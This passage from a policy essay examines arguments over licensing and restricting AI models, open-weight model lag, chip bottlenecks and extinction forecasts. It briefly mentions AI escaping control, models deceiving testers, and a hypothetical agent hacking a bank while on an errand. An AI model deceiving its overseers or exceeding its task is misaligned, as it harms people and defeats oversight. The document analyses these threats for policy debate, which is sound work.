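Licensing would leave fewer developers, which Kapoor and Narayanan think would create new dangers. In 2023 thousands of apps already ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit all of them. In the 2025 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. Safety research would suffer too, because only researchers inside the licensed companies would have full access to the best models. They also think licensing would help the leading companies.

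These are real drawbacks, though GPT-3.5 became dominant without any licensing law. Concentration also has one security advantage. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can repair it for every user at once, whereas nobody can recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that a single breach could defeat the whole policy. Thieves might steal a model's parameters, or engineers might discover a much cheaper way to train one. People the licensing rules had shut out would suddenly have the capability, and hospitals and power companies that had trusted the rules would be unprepared. The reply to Thompson warns of greater damage "when the dam eventually breaks".

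This is a good reason not to rely on nonproliferation alone, but a government could restrict models and strengthen hospitals at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions draw attention away from better defences. They offer little evidence for this, and the opposite is possible, since fear of a model may lead politicians to fund protections they had neglected for years. In 2025 they wrote that if fear of AI made governments take pandemic prevention more seriously, that would be a good outcome.

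In the 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan said that licensing was unenforceable and that it would stifle competition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, thought it very hard for both to be true, since a rule either stops people from building models or does not. He allowed one exception, a rule that hinders other developers but not enough to make anyone safe.

That exception may be quite common, because criminals, unlike honest firms, don't apply for licences. American encryption rules had this problem in the 1990s. American companies had to weaken the encryption in web browsers they sold abroad, which hurt their business and did very little to stop determined people from getting strong encryption elsewhere.

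Mowshowitz's objection is stronger as a point about degree. Suppose a hundred groups would build a dangerous model if the law allowed it, and licensing stops ninety. The rule would be badly enforced, but it would still reduce the danger unless the other ten were the only groups that would have done harm. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore need to show that the people who evade the rule are mostly the people to fear. This is easy to believe of hostile governments, which have money and their own data centres, but less obvious for a lone attacker who can download a model and could never train one.

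He also complained that, in worrying about concentration, they ignored the reasoning behind fears of extinction. If one uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, uniform hiring decisions would be a small harm to accept in order to prevent that. Narayanan and Kapoor largely granted this in the 2025 essay. They wrote that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that encouraging open models might make one harder to control. They reject nonproliferation because they think other dangers are more likely, chiefly people using AI for their own ends.

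### Uranium, bomb recipes and encryption

Supporters of nonproliferation often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even partial enforcement was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. They add that nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years, whereas each new digital technology with dangerous uses would bring calls for new controls.

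They prefer to compare AI to information. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress later passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly aided a crime by sharing instructions. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" for reading private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

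The encryption case shows how hard it is to contain software, but it is a convenient example for the case against licensing. Encryption mainly protects its users, and the government complained that it protected criminals as well. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful for breaking in as for making repairs. The 2026 reply also includes a less convenient precedent. After terrorists began using dynamite, the United States greatly expanded federal surveillance, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people accepted this.

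### When an intervention counts as extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan support some regulation, so they need a way to separate the measures they reject from the ones they accept. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it is precautionary, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. A measure need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs, particularly if something less restrictive would also work. By this standard, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, is only partly extraordinary. It is precautionary, but it would not bypass normal lawmaking if Congress passed it.

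Whether such a law burdens the wrong people depends on the kind of harm. A thief who uses a chatbot to plan a bank robbery is responsible for the robbery. But if an AI agent breaks into a bank's computers while running an errand for an innocent customer, the developer is the obvious one to hold responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan designed this criterion for misuse, and it protects companies much less when their systems do damage that no one intended.

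The two accept a fairly extensive set of measures. They support transparency requirements, audits, and safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test a company's AI for safety. They also favour whistleblower protections and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. They rank voluntary pre-release evaluations among the less extraordinary measures and think good ones could give defenders more time. They call export controls on AI chips a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree.

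Export controls don't fit the three marks well, because they are precautionary and restrict chip manufacturers that haven't attacked anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan consider them modest because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. Familiarity seems to influence their judgement a good deal, although it isn't one of the marks.

### Resilience against hackers and biological attacks

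The 2025 essay takes its account of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, two legal scholars who compared ways of governing new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, and liability comes after it. Resilience combines action before and after harm, since people prepare in advance to limit the damage later. Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach suits AI because it is so hard to know what a system will do before people use it.

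The measures they group under resilience include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts in government and building early warning systems. They expect most of these to help no matter how AI develops. They are less sure about promoting open-weight models and dividing authority among several regulators, which would help if AI remains a normal technology but could make superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these two measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

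Their example for cyberattacks is the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and teenagers brought down large shopping sites. Governments still let people use the internet, while companies began paying "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and distributed repairs faster. Engineers also built fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into software to see what breaks. Fuzzers have been better than unaided humans at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

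Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which could use AI to attack their own systems and find weak points before attackers do. They doubt that a model can provide this protection by refusing harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, a fraud that tricks people into revealing passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and trained staff can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email.

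These defences help only people who receive them in time. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Resilience therefore has to include getting fixes to users sooner after they are published, which is harder for a hospital with old equipment than for a browser company.

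Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps in these checks. These measures would also work against attackers who had never used AI. They are still a form of nonproliferation, applied to laboratory supplies. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that restrictions can work on physical things, but it means they disagree with supporters of controls partly about where to put the controls.

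Biological threats are also harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A company can copy a software repair to millions of computers for almost nothing, whereas a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, so the history of the internet gives more reason for confidence about cyberattacks than about epidemics.

### Attackers do not wait for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to reorganise their work. They admit in the reply to Thompson that this delay doesn't protect against misuse. A criminal who downloads a model doesn't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a medical regulator. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

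Slow adoption may even count against them, because the defenders are mostly organisations. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI for keeping records may also take five years to adopt it for security. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos argues that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. Clem Delangue, head of the open-model host Hugging Face, says in the same article that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face had used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach. However, Hugging Face is a technology company, so its success is weak evidence that a rural hospital could do the same.

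A reader can therefore reject the idea that AI is a normal technology and still accept much of the policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the 2025 essay, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions may be correct because AI is not normal, since slowing defenders would be reckless while their adversaries speed up. Conversely, if AI were too weak to help an attacker, there would be little need for either licensing or resilience.

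### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The record of open-weight models offers a check on Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that nonproliferation delays the spread of AI capabilities by only months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Most of the major releases listed since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch.

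How far open models lag depends on the tests used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research organisation's findings, puts the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On a test of assembling furniture from photographs, however, the gap was about seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions that are already public, so the private tests may give the more accurate figure.

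The figures on hacking matter most for misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes the gap as of October 2026. By then, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. GLM-5.2 was further behind on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, than on narrow tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

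These findings support Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a "few months", or perhaps two or three times that for some abilities. But they have a weakness as evidence against nonproliferation, because the gap shows how soon developers publish strong models when hardly anyone forbids it. If every country banned open-weight models, the gap might be much longer.

A ban in the United States alone would probably change little, though. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's count, about three months further behind than the Chinese leader. An American law could remove Ergo from the internet, but the more capable Kimi would still be available. Raschka compares only public models, so the companies' unreleased models may have a larger lead.

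### Computing power as a physical bottleneck

The concentration of advanced chips is a serious challenge to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite photographs to identify the cooling equipment on its roofs, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and estimated from sales figures which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data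 centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and would still have about eight times as much if the top of that range were correct.

American export controls are one cause. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory in 2026, falling to 11 times as much by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

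So there is a physical bottleneck, and it seems easier to police than Kapoor and Narayanan suggested. If researchers can measure a data centre in Inner Mongolia from photographs of its roof, governments can find the largest data centres without searching every office. A rule that covered only the biggest training runs would be practical for now.

But chips differ from uranium because each new bomb needs more uranium, while a leading model has to be trained on an enormous computer only once. Afterwards, anyone can copy its parameters for almost nothing. A shortage of chips can determine who builds the first model with some new ability, and how many copies a government can run at once. It does much less to keep that ability from a criminal who needs only one copy and can rent a few chips.

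The shortage hasn't kept Chinese developers far behind, either. In early December, Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, was about three months behind the best public American model, even though China has far less computing power. Catching up is cheaper than leading, partly because followers can learn which methods work. They can also use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be one reason an earlier Kimi model was so much weaker at hacking than in general. If that is right, American companies could widen the gap by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk, which would be much less intrusive than licensing everyone who trains a model.

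The Chinese site is enormous by the standards of 2023, with the computing power of 81,000 chips, each faster than any of the 384 that trained Falcon. A country can be far behind in computing power and still have plenty to build a model that would have led the world a few years earlier.

### Thompson's objection about unforeseen abilities

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Derek Thompson calls the 2025 essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI and agrees that the economy so far looks much as it predicted. But he asks what follows if the essay is wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not transform themselves into fighter jets. AI might improve itself, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance that it will be doing so by 2028 at 60%.

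According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson argues for extraordinary measures because AI models develop abilities that even their makers did not foresee. All general-purpose technologies bring new risks, but developers of electric motors could at least say what a motor would do. Thompson thinks a government may have to stop a company from selling its next model if nobody knows what that model can do.

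Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such powers have serious drawbacks and tend to grow, and that resilience helps wherever a danger comes from. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack that nobody predicted. This is a good answer for general precautions, but many defences depend on knowing the specific danger. Engineers can't repair a flaw they don't know about, and a laboratory that screens DNA orders has to know which sequences are dangerous.

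Unforeseen abilities are mainly a reason to test models before release, which Kapoor and Narayanan already accept as a voluntary practice. They are a weaker reason for licensing, because an official who grants licenses can't predict a model's abilities any better than its developer can. Thompson's point is strongest against open-weight models, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability after release can only warn people, whereas it could withdraw or restrict a closed model.

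### Restricting models for a while to buy time

Someone who accepts that every restriction will eventually fail could still want one that works for a few months. Suppose that hospitals need twelve months to fix a set of flaws, and that attackers will have a model able to exploit them in six, leaving the hospitals exposed for six months. A restriction that delays the attackers by three months halves that exposure. The delay doesn't help if the hospitals don't use it to fix the flaws, and the restriction does harm if it also keeps the model from the people making the repairs.

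The best way to buy time, therefore, is to let defenders use a model before everyone else. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. They write that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run", so they disagree with people who expect restrictions to do more than that.

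Later events offer some evidence of how much the extra time helped defenders. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos. Its developer, Z.ai, had published it by about early September, so defenders had roughly five months. In early October Lambert wrote that little had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start.

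A wave of serious flaws then appeared in widely used software, including PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. People in the industry called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes software companies will have to make, though he thinks it suits people who, like him, already expected a difficult period. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that emergency security teams were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

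His evidence does not quite support his claim about April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, some defenders had been using Mythos for months and may have fixed many of the flaws that an attacker would otherwise have found. An open release in April would have denied them that head start. The mild results in September are at least as good an argument for a temporary restriction as against one.

The shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models also leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to an AISI warning reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Governments can easily waste that time. In June, US intelligence allies warned that AI would dramatically speed up cyber threats within months. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), infighting in Washington was slowing the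 preparations, and officials were still debating how Anthropic should release its next models when GLM-5.2 came out in China. In August, the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly did not cover open models.

### Why governments have spent so little on resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience but admit that governments have done badly at it. In the reply to Thompson, they call the American record "underwhelming". Congress has to fund the work, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments then have to act. Decades of added procedures have given many people the power to block such work. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, they saw no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and safe harbours, which people on both sides of the argument support.

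Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison is less even than it looks, because they judge nonproliferation by how it would work in practice, with leaks and evasion, and resilience by what it could achieve if governments did it well. A weak government might find it easier to supervise a few AI companies than to improve security at thousands of hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan recognize that this is part of the appeal of restrictions, which the president can often impose alone. They still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, since the country will need it for the next technology too. That is sensible in the long term, but it does not help hospitals that could be attacked within the next year.

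They predict that governments which fail to invest in resilience will later impose harsher and less effective restrictions. If so, the case against licensing gets weaker each year that governments do not fund resilience. A government has more reason to delay a dangerous open-weight model, even by a few months, if it has not paid for defences good enough that it could expect to cope with the model's release.

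Resilience may also lack money because the wrong people have to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies, but a hospital that has to replace its computers because of somebody else's product might not see it that way. In the 2025 essay they suggested taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed, and a government could pay for hospital security in the same way.

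## Whether extinction probabilities can justify restrictions

Human extinction would be irreversible, unlike a cyberattack on a hospital with good backups. Supporters of licences, pauses and bans therefore often cite a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. If the chance is one in ten within a few decades, almost any restriction seems a small burden by comparison.

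In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody has given governments a good reason to believe any particular probability of extinction, and that a government owes people such a reason before it restricts their freedom. They did not offer a lower estimate. Progress in AI does not by itself refute their argument, since a machine can be very capable while nobody knows how likely it is to kill everyone.

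### Past cases, theories and guesses

An insurer can explain the price of a driver's policy using accident records from similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the risk estimate by a fifth. Political forecasts are less reliable, but a forecaster considering in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no reference class is ever plainly the right one, but they think every candidate for AI extinction fails badly. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

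Even plentiful data are of little use for estimating the chance of extinction when extinction lies far outside their range. The blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The death tolls of more than 13,000 recorded attacks followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will wipe out humanity within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven. A slight bend in the curve would make the figure a thousand times smaller.

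A forecaster can also reason from a theory, and asteroid impacts are the best example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin world agriculture. Nobody has witnessed such an impact, but a sceptic can check every step of the estimate. With AI, the unknowns are future inventions and how companies and governments will behave. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than the physics of asteroids. A machine's computing needs also do not show whether people could control it.

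The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, recently put the risk at between 10% and 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to guesses as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies, but they object when a government acts on a guess that it cannot explain to the people who bear the burden.

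*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, goes further, concluding that even perfect reasoners might never agree. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one theory predicted the evidence than its rival did. Suppose one person believes that AI will probably kill everyone and another believes that it will probably be fine. If both expected AI to improve for some years without a catastrophe, the ratio for those years is close to 1, and neither has much reason to change their odds. Some evidence may even push them further apart. If an AI model finds a great many unknown software flaws, the pessimist sees a sign that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's control over it, while the optimist sees a warning that will prompt regulators to act in time.

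This difficulty is real, but the essay overstates it. Theories about how AI might escape control also make predictions about existing systems, such as that more capable models will deceive their testers more often. If several years of tests come out one way, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. Such tests can support or undermine one step of the pessimist's argument, but they provide much less evidence about the last step, from a disobedient machine to the death of everyone.

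### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor took most of their figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they considered the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and described it in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another, with money as an incentive. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so on the long-term questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

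The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Among all superforecasters and subject experts, excluding seven who answered zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

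The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's aside that anyone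 who puts any stock in extinction forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were wrong about the price of clean hydrogen, for example, and the experts were further off.

The results support Narayanan and Kapoor's main point more strongly. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction, so a government cannot tell whose extinction probability is right by checking who was right about the Olympiad. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that combining forecasts would help, since forecasters may share the same biases. On the questions with known answers, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. But nearly everyone underestimated AI, and taking the median cannot remove an error that nearly all forecasters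 share.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey of May and June 2026, which asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of all people within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The estimate is 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

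These figures can't be compared with the 3% of 2022 to show whether experts have become more or less worried, because a disaster could qualify in the 2026 survey and still leave seven billion people alive. The new figures are relevant to another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that little evidence could change anyone's estimate of the risk. The panel's experts tied their estimates to the pace of AI progress, which people can observe, and thought it made a fivefold difference. But they might not revise their forecasts that much in practice, since the tournament's participants changed theirs very little.

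The panel also considered smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The groups nearly agree here, whereas in 2022 the AI experts had rated extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. One would expect this if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the value of a reference class, because the smaller disasters resemble past cyberattacks and infrastructure failures.

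Individuals' estimates still vary widely. Scribner lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. His remark made headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano's wording is less misleading than a percentage, which suggests a calculation that nobody has made.

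Estimates of the probability of "doom" vary partly because some people use the word to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. They also depend on who answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 1,321 who answered a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder form of this bias among AI researchers, who often enter the field because they believe AI will change the world. That is plausible, but researchers also have an obvious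 motive to think their own work harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor set such motives aside because people are using high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions.

The wording of a survey question can affect estimates of extinction risk more than the choice of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance of AI-caused extinction as a percentage, and the median was 2%. It then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever numbers come to mind first. Experts may be less suggestible than the public, but a government that relied on such a survey could justify almost any policy it liked by rewording the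 question.

### Two forecasters and the 1% floor

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record can't make up for a forecast nobody can explain, because a government can't tell from that record whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They support this with a calculation.

Forecasting contests commonly use two scoring rules. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave an event the probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² points if it happens and *q*² if it does not. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster receives ln *q* points if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not, so anyone who gave it a probability of zero loses infinitely many points if it happens.

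Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does the same except that he raises anything below 1% to 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and on those G is too high by half a percentage point on average. Narayanan and Kapoor find that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a forecaster can systematically overestimate rare risks without being detected.

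Narayanan and Kapoor's figures assume, oddly, that F and G forecast different events. Most of the difference between F's and G's scores is then luck, because one of them may have had harder questions. If both answer the same questions, the luck largely cancels out. The number of forecasts needed is roughly 2.7*V*/*d*², where *d* is F's average advantage per question and *V* is the variance of the difference between their scores. For the logarithmic score, *d* is about 0.000025. If F and G forecast different events, *V* is about 0.5 and about 2 billion forecasts are needed, even more than Narayanan and Kapoor's rough estimate. If they forecast the same events, they score identically on 99 questions in a hundred, so *V* falls to about 0.000025 and about 108,000 forecasts are needed.

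| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same events, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The formula is only approximate for rare events, but the gaps between the rows are too large for that to matter. Forecasting tournaments already ask everyone the same questions, and an organiser who wanted to catch G would ask only about unlikely events. A thousand such questions is a lot compared with the 172 in the 2022 tournament, but it is not impossible.

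Besides, G is hard to catch mainly because G's errors are so small. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and that forecaster is easier to catch. If the forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that is enough to reject the 1% estimate at the usual 95% confidence level.

The calculation therefore does not show what Narayanan and Kapoor want it to. Their better argument is that forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. Someone who judges the risk of rare earthquakes and bank failures very well may have no insight into superintelligent AI. Asking them more earthquake questions would not settle whether they do, and no one can ever score forecasts of extinction itself.

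Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the logarithmic score gives unsure forecasters a reason to inflate their answers, because it penalizes low forecasts so heavily when a rare event happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% and that it is one in a million. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the forecaster gets the best expected score by answering about 5%, the average. But 5% is the forecaster's actual probability of disaster, and the right one to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention. The scoring rule therefore hasn't inflated the answer, though the 10% estimate may be badly founded.

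### Acting on beliefs that people can reasonably reject

The poor evidence for extinction probabilities would matter less if they were used only to start a conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using them to justify restrictions because, under a principle of legitimacy they take from liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open-weight models. It would certainly burden the people and companies who use such models, and a government would have to justify that burden by a danger that many informed people consider remote.

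The principle explains why an extinction probability alone is not enough to justify restrictions. An official who closes a factory because of a contaminated river can show its neighbours the measurements, but citing the median of a survey shows only that some experts are worried.

Taken literally, though, the principle would forbid many policies. Central banks raise interest rates because of inflation forecasts that reasonable economists reject, and governments have closed schools in epidemics based on disputed models. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the worst of this problem by asking for more justification as a policy becomes more burdensome. They accept forecasts of economic disruption as a guide to less burdensome measures.

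Everyone else's freedom matters too. A company that releases a model that might cause a catastrophe exposes people who never agreed to the risk, and a government that allows the release relies on the belief that the risk is tolerable. Reasonable people can reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a sound rule for speech or religion. For activities that might kill bystanders, governments often put the burden on the other side, as they do with new medicines and aircraft. Choosing between the two rules for AI requires a view of how dangerous it is, which people dispute.

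CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported from a poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This makes it harder to describe restrictions as the fears of a small community of AI safety researchers, imposed on everybody else. But public opinion does not decide whether restrictions are justified either, because a majority can be unreasonable and the principle exists partly to protect minorities.

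### Uncertainty cuts both ways

Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by telling governments to reject policies that restrict AI development. They call such policies unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). An early commenter on the essay asked how they could know this. No one can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the risk can't be estimated.

The objection succeeds against the word "unnecessary", because ignorance about a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. If astronomers had reliable evidence that aliens would land in twenty years, governments would have no reference class or theory for estimating the danger, but they would be foolish to do nothing. The claim that restrictions increase the risk is also a forecast about the same unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no number or track record for it and promised the argument in a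 later essay. Their later work gives reasons, chiefly that licensing leaves a few companies in control and everyone else unprepared, but these are qualitative, and their opponents have qualitative reasons too.

An estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction cannot by itself justify a burdensome restriction if it is high, or leaving AI unregulated if it is low.

An employee of Metaculus, the forecasting site, defended the numbers more directly, arguing that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, using words such as "negligible" or "unlikely" that readers understand very differently. Numbers let two people see how much they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to this, the example of Lina Khan, who bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Evidently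 people can agree on a number and still disagree about whether it is frightening.

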